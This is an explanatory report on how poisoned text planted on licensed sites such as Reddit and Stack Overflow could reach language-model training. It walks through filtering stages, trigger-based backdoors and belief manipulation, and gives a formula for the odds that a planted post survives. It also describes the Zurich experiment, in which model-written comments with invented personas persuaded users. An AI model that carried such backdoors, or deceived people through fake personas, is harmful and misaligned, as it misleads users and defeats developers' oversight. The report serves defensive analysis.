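# Licensed Forums, Question-and-Answer Sites and Publishers as a Route for Poisoned Training Data

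## What is data poisoning, and how does text from a website get into a model?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. The attacker plants text, called a poisoned document, where the developer will collect it for training, without touching the finished model or breaking into the developer's computers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable because they learn from trillions of words, and the developer does not know who wrote most of them.

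Forums and question-and-answer sites consist almost entirely of user-generated content, meaning text from a site's users rather than its owner or staff. AI developers have long collected such text from the open web, and some now also pay for it, as they pay publishers for articles and archives.

Suppose someone with a free account on a home-appliance forum posts that Tarnwick kettles never need descaling. Tarnwick is an invented company and the claim is false, but the post looks like thousands of others. The post would have to pass through many steps before a chatbot could repeat its claim to someone shopping for a kettle, and most of those steps have nothing to do with detecting lies.

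### The stages of training

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. The model learns most of what it knows about kettles, or anything else, at this stage. The best public account of the process is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and code along with its models. Their pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Commercial laboratories publish far less, so outsiders can only guess how closely they follow the same process.

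Mid-training continues the same prediction exercise on a much smaller collection, which developers choose for its quality or to strengthen a particular skill. For Olmo 3, it came to 100 billion tokens, under 2 per cent of the pretraining total. A small collection can still have a large influence. Ettinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, and they reserve for mid-training the sources that are valuable but too small to matter in pretraining. An archive of good answers bought from a question-and-answer site would fit that description well.

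Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that uses tools. Developers train the model on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), on pairs of answers where one is better (preference tuning), and on tasks whose results they can score (reinforcement learning). Outsiders have little access to this stage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume that post-training data is privately curated and safe, and ask whether something a model learnt in pretraining can survive post-training.

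### Three routes from a site to a developer

The kettle post can leave the forum through a web crawl, in which software visits public pages one after another and copies them. Common Crawl is a free archive of such copies, and the larger developers also run their own crawlers. A site's owner can use a small file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their crawlers respect this file, though Anthropic adds "where appropriate".

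Some sites, such as Wikipedia, instead publish a data dump, a file of their whole content that anyone may download. A dump is a snapshot of the site at one moment, so it can include an edit that somebody reverses an hour later. Dumps also tend to need less cleaning than crawled pages. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues stripped the markup from a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia and dropped pages of 25 words or fewer.

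The remaining route is the licensed feed, which is content that a platform delivers to a developer under contract, as a live stream or as bulk files. A feed can contain material that no crawler would find. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions partnerships that may give access to non-public archives and metadata, and adds that OpenAI does not enter partnerships solely to obtain public data.

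OpenAI published that summary because European Union law now requires it to. The summary follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which has separate headings for public datasets, commercially licensed data and data that the developer has crawled. (Common Crawl goes under public datasets because a third party compiles it, but in this report it counts as web crawl.) A developer must describe its crawling at some length, but for licensed data it need only state whether it has signed such contracts and whether they cover text, images or other media. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about the contracts they are party to, but this doesn't help anyone trying to trace a poisoned document. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, confirms that Anthropic has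 licensed text and images, but neither it nor OpenAI's summary names any licensors.

Open-weight models, whose finished parameters anyone can download, are hardly better documented. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 27 of them and credited only five with disclosing how the developer acquired its data. None met their criterion for disclosing which subject areas the text came from. Outsiders can therefore see little of the text's provenance, the record of where it came from, who wrote it and how the developer obtained it.

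### Training and retrieval

A forum post can also reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval, which does not train or change the model. When a user asks a question, the system looks up pages and uses them to write its answer. The same contract often covers both training and retrieval. For example, OpenAI lists the right to display partners' content in its products alongside access to their archives.

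With retrieval, the claim about Tarnwick could appear in an answer the day after somebody posts it, probably with a link to the forum, and it should disappear once a moderator deletes the post and the search index updates. Training is slower and harder to undo. OpenAI's crawler gathered pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026 and the model went on sale in the EU on 3 September, so a post from that May would have taken about four months to appear in the model's answers. The claim would have appeared without a link, and deleting the post would not have changed the model.

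The European Commission also distinguishes between the two. Developers need not report material that a model looks up unless the model also learns from it, although the Commission acknowledges in a footnote that such material may significantly influence the output. The distinction matters because a chatbot that repeats a falsehood from a forum may simply have looked up the page, so the repetition alone does not show that anyone poisoned its training data.

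### From raw page to training text

Developers do not train on pages as they find them. The usual steps are these, though the order varies and some developers skip rewriting.

| Step | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code, menus and other clutter around the text |
| Rule-based filters | Pages from blocklisted sites, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases |
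| Language filter | Text in languages the developer does not want |
| Removal of duplicates | Exact copies, near copies and passages that recur across many pages |
| Quality filter | Pages that a classifier scores as poor |
| Rewriting by a model | The original wording, and much garbled text with it |
| Mixing of sources | Text beyond the share that the developer allots to a source, topic or quality band |

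Few crawled documents are used in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Rule-based and language filters left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. After selection by topic and quality, 3.15 billion documents, about one in eighty of the original number, contributed at least one token to pretraining. The kettle post would have a better chance than that, since a readable English page does much better than the average item in a crawl.

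Rules alone let a lot of worthless text through. *FLUX* (2026) cites several existing pipelines to show that removing text with little meaning usually takes a trained classifier. What such a classifier rewards depends on its examples. For Olmo 3, the good examples included ELI5, a collection of explanations that Reddit users wrote for one another, and several sets of chatbot conversations. A clear, friendly forum answer about limescale will probably score well whether or not it is true, and nothing in the table checks facts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) observes that these filters also judge whole documents, so a planted comment is generally kept or removed along with the page around it.

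Removing duplicates limits crude flooding. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an Arabic-centred model whose training data was filtered by breaking each document into overlapping fragments of 13 characters and, for most sources, looking for pairs of documents that share about 85 per cent of their fragments. A hundred copies of the kettle post would be reduced to one or a few.

Mixing can instead increase the amount of poisoned text, because developers repeat text that they rate highly, and a poisoned document with a high enough score would be repeated too. For Olmo 3, the best documents in a topic could appear up to seven times. In one selection curve from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40 per cent of documents are dropped and the top 5 per cent are included seven times.

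Forum text can be used again in mid-training, after a model has rewritten it. For Olmo 3, a commercial model (GPT-4o mini) turned Reddit posts and their replies into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 billion of the 100 billion mid-training tokens. The posts came only from communities with an academic bent. A confident false answer in a chemistry community might have qualified, and it would have become an exam question with none of the poster's own wording. Graf and colleagues found that plain claims often survive this kind of rewriting, whereas strings of random characters almost never do.

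Filter settings also differ from source to source, sometimes for good reasons. *Jais 3* describes a filter that looked for common Arabic words and removed 56 per cent of a collection of hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad, because the texts carried vowel marks and the word list did not. A developer who has seen a filter remove much of a good source will be inclined to loosen it for the next one. It is harder to tell whether developers also loosen filters for text they buy.

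### What a poisoner may want

The first kind of poisoning is the backdoor, which makes a model behave in a certain way only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A backdoored model might recommend kettles fairly unless the user's question contains the attacker's phrase, in which case it would recommend only Tarnwick. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, because the tester does not know the phrase.

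Belief manipulation shifts what the model says on a subject for every user, without needing a trigger. The kettle post would have this effect if it worked. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that always prefers HP printers to Epson ones. They count the attack as successful on a given question if the model assigns a higher probability to "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson" than to the same sentence with the names swapped. This is a low bar, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. A model might also lean towards HP without any poison, so the success rate is meaningful only when compared with that of an unpoisoned model.

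The third kind is general damage. The attacker wants to make the model worse rather than spread a message, for instance by making it answer questions about kettles with gibberish or confusing it about which company built it. The categories overlap. Zhang and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish only in response to a trigger, so their attack was both a backdoor and a form of general damage.

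Intent separates poisoning from ordinary error. A kettle owner who believes that Tarnwick kettles never need descaling may post the same sentence as an attacker, and the model will learn the same thing from it. A developer looking at one post cannot tell the two apart, although a pattern across many posts or accounts may reveal a campaign.

### The attacker and the four steps

The attacker considered here is an outsider who can post or submit text like any other user. The attacker has no access to the developer's systems, data or staff, and does not know which sources the developer trains on, how it sets its filters, the model's architecture, or what happens in post-training. Graf and colleagues make similar assumptions but let the attacker run filtering tools that developers have made public. The definition excludes dishonest platform employees, hackers who alter the platform's database,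 developers who poison their own models, and website owners, who can publish whatever they like on their sites.

For such an outsider to succeed, four things must happen in turn.

1. The site accepts the text, and moderators and other users leave it up long enough to matter.
2. The text reaches the developer, by crawl, dump or licensed feed.
3. The text survives processing.
4. The text changes the model, and the change lasts through post-training.

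The first three steps together fix the inclusion probability, the chance that one planted text ends up in the final training data:

P(included) = P(stays up) × P(delivered, if it stays up) × P(survives processing, if delivered)

This adapts a formula that Graf and colleagues built for comments on ordinary web pages. In an invented example, if the forum leaves up half of such posts, the feed carries 90 per cent of those, and 10 per cent of those survive processing, the inclusion probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 4.5 per cent. The attacker would then need about 22 posts for each one that reaches training. Because the factors multiply, the attack fails if any one of them is near zero. For example, anyone with money can place an advert on thousands of websites, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because the adverts load only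 after the crawler has taken its copy.

The evidence on the fourth step comes from experiments in which Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues put poisoned documents straight into a training set, up to 0.1 per cent of it, and measure what the model does afterwards. Their results apply to an attacker who has already completed the first three steps. Graf and colleagues estimated those earlier steps for comment boxes on the open web, many of which accept posts from people with no account. A licensed forum differs at each of those steps: it has moderators, its text is supplied under a contract instead of collected by a crawler, and the developer may choose filters specifically for that source.

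## What have forums, question-and-answer sites and publishers sold to AI developers?

Reddit, a discussion site made up of thousands of communities called subreddits, has the largest known contracts for user-generated content. It has had to disclose some details of these contracts to investors because it listed its shares in March 2024. In a draft of its listing documents, Reddit reported over a billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023 and claimed that many of the leading language models had already been trained on them. Selling access was then a new business for Reddit, so most of that earlier use was presumably free.

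### Reddit's contracts with Google and OpenAI

On 22 February 2024 Reddit announced that it had licensed its posts to Google. Fortune (2024) valued the deal at roughly $60 million, and *Reddit's reported $60 million data deal with Google* (Robison, 2024) gave the same sum as a yearly payment. Reddit declined to answer questions about the terms. It also gained access to Google's AI models, so cash may be only part of what it received.

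Reddit's listing documents give firmer numbers but don't name the buyers. 9to5Mac's *Reddit IPO finally official; AI data harvesting deal was with Google* quotes Reddit's disclosure that in January 2024 it signed data licensing arrangements worth $203.0 million in total. They ran for two to three years, and Reddit expected at least $66.4 million of the total in 2024.

Google probably accounts for most of the $203 million but not all of it, since three years at $60 million a year would come to $180 million. Later accounts tend to attribute the whole sum to one customer. *Feeding the machines*, a market survey by the data consultancy Neudata, credits it to Google. Similarweb, a web-analytics company, mentions it under the OpenAI deal, which fits poorly because OpenAI did not sign until May 2024. Other companies were also buying Reddit's data. In March 2024, Cision's *New Agreement Provides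 Access to Unfiltered Consumer Conversations* announced that the public-relations company would receive Reddit's full data stream.

OpenAI pays Reddit about $70 million a year, according to an outside estimate reported in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). As a rough check, Reddit's *3. Revenue* (2026), a note to its annual accounts, puts revenue from everything except advertising at $15.2 million in 2023, $114.7 million in 2024 and $140.0 million in 2025. Data licensing is only part of that revenue, but the rise of nearly $100 million in 2024, the year the contracts began, almost certainly came from licensing.

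At the end of 2025, Reddit expected its existing long-term contracts, mostly content licences, to bring in $118.9 million in 2026 and only $24.8 million in 2027, according to the same note. The 2026 figure is slightly below the two press estimates' total of $130 million, so either one estimate is too high or some payments depend on use and are not included in the figure. The 2027 money would last about two and a half months at the 2026 rate. Unless Reddit signs new contracts, most of its guaranteed licensing income stops in the first half of 2027.

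### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, sells its content through OverflowAPI, an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. Google signed up in February 2024 and OpenAI on 6 May. OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024) and Stack Overflow's own version (2024) have almost the same wording. Both describe more than 59 million questions and answers, which the companies call vetted, and neither gives a price. Stack Overflow was also to use OpenAI's models to help build its own AI product, so here too part of the payment may have been in services.

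Wikimedia Enterprise is the paid service of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia. It offers bulk snapshots of articles and a live stream of changes to them, and its announced customers include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Anyone may copy Wikipedia for free if they credit it and share adaptations on the same terms, and the same holds for most of what users write on Stack Overflow. Customers are therefore paying mainly for speed, reliability and a tidy format, since a developer who needs only last month's text can use the free dump.

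### News and academic publishers

Neudata counted five publicly known AI data deals for 2023, 42 for 2024 and four for the first months of 2025. Many of the sellers are publishers. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of news deals in the trade publication Press Gazette. It includes a contract worth up to $50 million a year for Meta to use content from News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, in its AI products. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, has a deal with Amazon that pays according to use. The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI and settled by signing a commercial agreement with it.

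Some sellers hand over an archive once, and others keep supplying new text. In *AI Data Licensing Deals*, the newsletter writer magis lists a one-time fee of $23 million to the academic publisher Wiley for articles and books it had already published, and a multi-year agreement that gives OpenAI both the back catalogue and the new articles of Le Monde. An archive sale is of little use to someone who wants to plant text now, because the buyer receives only what was published before the sale. Staff and commissioned writers produce most of what publishers sell, so someone with only a free account has far less opportunity to plant text there than on Reddit.

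Not every forum has sold its content to AI developers. Mumsnet, a British parenting site, is suing OpenAI, as are the New York Times and several other publishers. Tobitt counts around a dozen claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023.

### What a licensed feed contains

Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* is the most informative public description of a licensed feed. Through Reddit's Data API, Google receives real-time, structured content, along with "enhanced signals" that help it understand, display and train on the content. Google does not define these signals. Votes are an obvious candidate, and the signals might also include information that Reddit doesn't make public.

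A web crawler may visit the forum page with the kettle post from the previous section today, next month or never. If it does, it copies the question and all the replies as one page, and text extraction may well drop the vote count. A feed delivers the post moments after it is written, as a separate record that can include the community's name, the time of posting, a link to the message the post answers and a score.

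Scores are useful because they let a developer sort text without reading it. Every Reddit post starts with one upvote, and users' votes then raise or lower its score. On Stack Overflow, users vote on answers, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted, and the site keeps earlier versions of edited posts. A developer could keep only answers above some score, or give higher-scoring answers more weight. It could also pair a question with its accepted answer for supervised fine-tuning, or a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one for preference tuning. In the kettle case, a few friendly votes for the Tarnwick claim would then count as evidence that it was a good answer.

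Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, confirmed that buyers use its data for more than pretraining. In the transcript that Reddit (2026) published of its earnings call on 30 July, he listed the uses as training, post-training ("to teach models how to talk"), grounding (basing an answer on retrieved text) and serving as a search index. He did not say which buyers use the data for which purpose. His remark casts some doubt on Hu and colleagues' assumption that post-training data is safe. If forum posts go into post-training, outsiders may be able to get poisoned text into that stage. How carefully developers select those posts is not public.

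On the same call, Huffman put the total at 26 billion posts and comments, a billion of them added since the first quarter, or roughly 11 million a day. No buyer can have people read that much, so any checking must be mostly automatic.

### Training, display or both

The public wording of a contract often doesn't make clear whether the buyer may train on the text, show it in answers, or both. The table lists what companies and reporters have disclosed.

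| Contract | Training | Display in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | Yes, in Google's own statement | Yes, across Google's products |
| Reddit and OpenAI | Not mentioned in Similarweb's summary | Yes, in ChatGPT and other products |
| Stack Overflow and OpenAI | Implied: OpenAI will use the content to "improve its AI models" | Yes, with credit to Stack Overflow |
| Business Insider and OpenAI | Yes, as Robison reported, for $10 million a year | Not mentioned |
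| News Corp and Meta | Unclear: for use in Meta's "AI products" | Probably |
| Reach and Amazon | Unclear: for the Nova model and the Alexa assistant | Probably |

Huffman's list suggests that at least some of Reddit's contracts cover training, and OpenAI may well be one of the buyers he meant. But OpenAI says it does not enter partnerships solely to obtain public data, and most of Reddit was public when OpenAI signed, so it probably also wanted display rights, faster delivery or the extra signals.

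Newer deals seem to lean towards displaying content in AI answers rather than training on it. Tobitt notes that publishers' contracts commonly let a chatbot consult articles when a user asks a question, and that the first AI deals Google announced with publishers, in December 2025, do not mention licensing. According to CJR, Reddit's executives have floated a price that rises as the site becomes more important to AI answers. If payment depends on use in answers, developers have a reason to build retrieval around the licensed feed. They could still train on the same feed if the contract allows it.

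### Reddit closes its open routes

While Reddit was selling its feed, it was also closing off ways to collect the same text for free. It began blocking most automated crawlers in the summer of 2024. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had scraped the site more than a hundred thousand times after claiming to have stopped. CJR reports that by that August Reddit had also barred the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps copies of old web pages, from most of the site so that AI companies could not collect the text from the archive.

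The biggest changes came in 2026 and concern RSS, a simple format that lets software fetch a page's newest items without logging in, and the free public version of the Data API, which researchers and makers of small apps use. In August a Reddit employee wrote that the company would continue to support limited public access to the API, but by 30 September Reddit had set an end date. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) gives the timetable.

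| Date | What Reddit does |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | Stops accepting new requests for public API access |
| 13 November 2026 | Ends RSS feeds |
| 12 January 2027 | Starts removing access from apps and users that have not registered or responded to it |
| March 2027 | Closes public API access for everyone who remains |

Only partners with written agreements are exempt (MediaPost, *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements*, 2026). Other users of the API, including volunteer moderators who run their own helper bots, must move to Reddit's app platform or negotiate a contract. Academic researchers also lose their free access, which will make it harder for outsiders to check what the feed contains.

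On 29 October Reddit went further and announced that it would become a site mainly for logged-in users. The change is limited for now. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that tests begin outside the United States in the last quarter of 2026. Visitors without an account can still open the homepage and any post they reach through a search engine or a shared link, and Reddit has not decided what else they will see. A logged-out crawler with a list of links might therefore still be able to copy pages if it got past the block.

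Huffman gave Fischer three reasons for the change: a better experience for users, a stronger advertising business and protection against bots that scrape the site. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, believes only two of the three and thinks the company's real aim is to make more money for shareholders. Protecting the text also helps Reddit make money, since nobody will pay much for a feed of posts that anyone can copy. Reddit has found that most unauthorised scraping takes place on pages open to people without an account.

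### The contracts come up for renewal

These closures make the feed more valuable to buyers just as the first contracts near their end. In July 2026 news outlets reported that Reddit was considering whether to renew with Google. *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, explained that AI answers in Google's search results were taking visitors away from Reddit and that $60 million a year no longer made up for the loss.

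On the call of 30 July, one analyst placed the renewals early in the first quarter of 2027, which fits the drop in guaranteed income. Another asked whether Reddit might license nothing to Google and OpenAI in 2027. Huffman replied that "the range of outcomes is wide" and that Reddit would decide separately about training, ordinary search links and AI summaries. He also described a growing market with other buyers. The company announced no new deal, and its shares fell 21 per cent the next day, their worst fall since the listing, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

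Investors may have been disappointed more about the prospects for licensing than about its current income, because licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. Reddit made $48 million from everything other than advertising in the third quarter, about 5 per cent of its revenue, though that was 35 per cent more than a year earlier. Fischer reports that Reddit will keep licensing its content. By early December 2026, neither Reddit nor its two big customers had announced that the contracts would be renewed or ended.

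If Google's licence lapsed, Reddit's text could remain in Google's models. Google said in 2024 that the agreement did not change its use of pages its crawlers could already reach, including for training. Whether Google could keep using text it has already received depends on terms that neither company has published.

### Why the feed's share grows

These changes affect the supply of new posts, not old text. Web archives and developers' own disks hold copies of Reddit from earlier years, and a model trained in 2027 may well learn from them.

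Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer used to gather 60 million new Reddit posts a month from a licensed feed and another 40 million by crawling, with no overlap. The feed supplied 60 per cent. If blocks and login pages cut the crawl to 5 million, the feed's share rises to 92 per cent. The two routes would really overlap a great deal, but the feed's share would still rise. A developer that respects the blocks will get almost all its fresh Reddit text under contract, and one that ignores them risks being sued, as Anthropic was. Courts have yet to settle how far the law protects public posts from scraping, so "lawful" here roughly means collected without a dispute.

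In September 2025 Reddit joined other companies in backing Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a site publish its payment terms for AI developers instead of negotiating with each one. When CJR wrote about the standard a few weeks later, no major AI company had committed to honouring it.

The closures make it harder to plant text in some developers' training data and easier in others'. Developers without a contract, such as the non-profit laboratory behind Olmo 3, will receive fewer new Reddit posts and so fewer poisoned ones. Developers with a contract, including two of the largest, receive a post almost as soon as someone writes it, without a crawler having to find the page. For them, the chance of delivery in the formula given earlier may be close to one, although a buyer can still take only some communities or only high-scoring posts. The first factor, whether the post stays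 up, then depends on the platform's moderators and users.

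## Can an outsider plant text on a licensed site and keep it there?

An outsider can post on Reddit or Stack Overflow within minutes of opening a free account. Both sites do most of their checking after publication, so the attacker's main problem is keeping the text up. At newspapers, by contrast, an editor must approve an article before it appears, but published articles usually stay up.

| | Reddit | Stack Overflow | News publishers |
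|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit text | Anyone with an account, within each community's rules | Anyone with an account | Staff, freelancers, news agencies and advertisers; readers in comment boxes |
| Checks before it appears | Automatic rules and filters | Automatic spam blocks | An editor, sometimes a fact-checker |
| Checks afterwards | Volunteer moderators, votes, reports from users, company filters | Votes, flags, volunteer spam hunters, moderators | Corrections and withdrawals |

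### How Reddit checks a post

Suppose somebody posts the claim about Tarnwick kettles in a Reddit community for home appliances. Volunteer moderators run almost all of Reddit's more than 100,000 communities. They write each community's rules, remove posts that break them and ban users.

AutoModerator, a program that checks new posts and comments against conditions the moderators have set, does much of the routine work. It can remove a post, flag it for a person to review, or reply with a warning. *AppealMod* (2023) notes that a volunteer moderator first developed the program, and that moderators often turn to outside tools because the platform's own are inadequate. Reddit built AutoModerator into the site in 2015. According to *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), moderation struggled to keep up with the site's growth before then and settled into a stable pattern afterwards.

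AutoModerator is now about ten times as active as all the other known bots on Reddit put together, according to *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026). The study collected 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots and traced what each had posted since 2005. AutoModerator, counted separately, had written more than 600 million comments since July 2015.

AutoModerator is good at enforcing exact rules, such as a ban on certain links. The kettle claim is an ordinary sentence about limescale, so it may well not match any of AutoModerator's conditions. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found that bots were more likely to remove content in busier communities, but that people were still needed for the grey areas, where bots apply their rules too rigidly. It also found the human moderators' decisions generally fair, but even a fair moderator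 has no reason to remove the claim without knowing that it is false.

Reddit is now trying to automate some of that judgement. In August 2026 it announced Rules Hub, which uses language models to decide whether a post fits the intent of a community's rule. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities and was offering it to all new ones. Rules Hub should catch reworded rule-breaking that a keyword list would miss. But it would catch a false claim about kettles only if the community has a rule against false claims and the model can tell the claim is false.

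### What votes do

Votes are Reddit's other filter. Readers who live with hard water may vote the kettle post down and explain why in a reply. Reddit will then show the post less prominently, but it stays on the site with its low score, which a buyer of the feed can use or ignore.

Readers also upvote text they like, whether or not it is true or written by a person. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran a detector of machine-written text over nine million long comments posted between 2022 and 2024 in 51 popular subreddits. Where there were enough comments, they compared the scores of machine-written and human comments from the same subreddit and month. They found no reliable difference in 76 of 102 comparisons, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. The exception was r/worldnews in June 2023. The comparison is fairly loose because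 they did not match comments by topic or by the author's popularity, but it gives no sign that voters generally punish machine-written text.

In the same study, machine-written text made up a very small share of long comments in most places, but it reached 8.5 per cent in r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.3 per cent in r/askscience that July. These figures are cautious because La Cava and colleagues counted a comment only when the detector's confidence was at least 99 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 95 per cent doubled the estimate. About 2 per cent of active users posted all of the machine-written comments.

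*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It applied two detectors to 223,775 comments from 149 communities and found that machine-written text had not grown faster where people go for information than in a control group. One detector's result for the informational communities was 5.7 per cent lower relative to the controls, and the other showed almost no difference. Because the test compares two groups, it would miss a rise that affected both equally. The result still counts against the idea that chatbots have flooded the advice communities in particular, whose text a developer would most want.

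The studies show that a fluent machine-written comment can remain in a well-known subreddit and collect votes like any other. Neither study measures poisoning, since many people use a chatbot to tidy up an honest answer and an attacker can write a false one by hand.

### What Reddit's own figures count

Reddit also runs its own systems to look for spam and fake accounts across the whole site. According to its most recent figures, from mid-2026, these systems block about 23 million views of spam, catch roughly 25,000 posts and comments and cancel close to two million fake votes each day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views*; Engadget, *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*). Reddit also says that users saw 20 per cent less spam in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. Its language models now look for suspicious activity from the moment somebody opens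 an account.

Reddit gains roughly 11 million posts and comments each day, and the number of posts caught equals about one in 440 of them. This figure appears to leave out the many more that moderators and AutoModerator remove. The low number could mean that spam is rare or that most of it gets through.

The claim about a 20 per cent fall has a similar weakness. Reddit's measure of how much spam users saw can include only the spam that somebody eventually recognised. Its regular transparency reports cannot fill the gap. They cover content removed from the site, accounts suspended and legal requests received, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*, a filing that California required.

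The two million fake votes are more informative here because they show that someone is putting considerable effort into changing scores on Reddit. A developer who treats a high score as a mark of quality relies on Reddit to catch fake votes, and how often Reddit succeeds is unknown.

Reddit lets users hide their posting history, and PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* reports that moderators saw bot farms using the feature to conceal that their accounts were working together. Reddit's automatic systems can still see the hidden history but volunteer moderators cannot, so part of the checking has in effect moved from volunteers to Reddit.

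### The Zurich experiment

The best test of Reddit's defences came from a study of whether language models could change people's minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted comments written by the models in r/changemyview, a community where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, places the community among the top 1 per cent by popularity and calls it well moderated. Its rules forbid undisclosed AI text.

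According to iAfrica, the researchers used 34 accounts to post over 1,700 comments, or about 50 per account and perhaps 14 a day in total. For some comments, one model guessed a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and another wrote a reply tailored to that profile. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers say they read every comment before posting it to check that it was harmless.

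The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, and they told the community on 26 April. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces their announcement in full. By then Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and the other 13 were still active. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* attributes the removals to automated spam filters that had "shadowbanned" the accounts, hiding their posts from everyone else without telling the account holder.

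After the comments were found, the moderators deliberately left up those from the 13 surviving accounts so that members could read them in context, but locked them so that nobody could reply. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit then suspended those accounts as well. A comment from the first weeks of the experiment could have been public for about five months.

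The announcement suggests that Reddit removed most of the accounts before the moderators complained, since the researchers' own list already showed them as removed. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, ask why Reddit waited for the complaint before it banned the accounts. That is still a fair question about the remaining 13, and Reddit has not explained why its filters missed them.

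The case gives a rough value for the first factor in the inclusion formula, the chance that a post stays up. If all the accounts posted equally often and removing an account hid everything it had written, about 38 per cent of the comments survived. If some comments were visible for weeks before the filters acted, more than 38 per cent were up long enough for somebody to copy them. The estimate rests on only one team's accounts in one community, so another team's comments could survive at a much higher or lower rate.

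The kettle claim might be harder to plant and keep in place, because plenty of readers can check whether a kettle needs descaling, while they cannot check a stranger's story about his own life. On the other hand, many smaller communities have neither r/changemyview's explicit ban on undisclosed AI comments nor members who are used to picking arguments apart.

The experiment is weak evidence about persuasion. Alpert and Adams point out that the researchers did not control for other bots or deleted posts, and that some of the users they "persuaded" may themselves have been language models. The experiment also provides no evidence about training. Retraction Watch states that OpenAI's agreement with Reddit lets OpenAI train on the site's content. The agreement was in force throughout the experiment, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of the 1,700 comments were used to train a model.

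### Does Reddit catch most manipulation?

Reddit's chief legal officer said in response that "we were able to detect many of these fake accounts" and that the company would keep improving its detection. Reddit detected 21 of the 34 accounts and missed the other 13.

The Zurich case is unusual because the researchers handed over a list, which attackers don't normally do. Outsiders can therefore estimate what share the filters missed, although Alpert and Adams doubt that the list was complete. Unnoticed campaigns don't appear in transparency reports or newspapers, and those that are noticed tend to count as successes for detection. Both the platform's figures and the known cases are therefore bound to make detection look better than it is.

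The company's claim may still be true. Most manipulation is probably crude, such as the same advert pasted hundreds of times, and Reddit may well catch nearly all of it. But a poisoner who writes a few dozen ordinary-looking posts hardly affects the total. Reddit could therefore stop 95 per cent of manipulative posts and still miss most of the careful ones, and readers couldn't tell from its published numbers.

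Moderators are in no better position to judge. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a study of a subreddit whose members work out together whether a picture or video is real, cites research showing that moderators often lack reliable automatic tools and fall back on rules of thumb and slow manual review. Sun and colleagues found that the known bot population on Reddit has shrunk since early 2022, but they counted only accounts that users had openly labelled as bots. They warn that language models may have made the others harder to spot.

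### What happens when volunteers lose their tools

Moderators have long used outside programs that read and act on Reddit through its free Data API. Two rounds of restrictions have affected these programs. The first came in July 2023, when Reddit began charging heavy users of the API, and the second is the closure due to finish in March 2027.

Before the 2023 change, Reddit promised that moderators' tools and bots would keep their free access. It added that moderators already took 93 per cent of their actions through Reddit's own website and apps, according to Fortune (2023). Counting actions can understate the importance of outside tools, because a single outside program can find a network of fake accounts that moderators then ban with a few clicks on the website.

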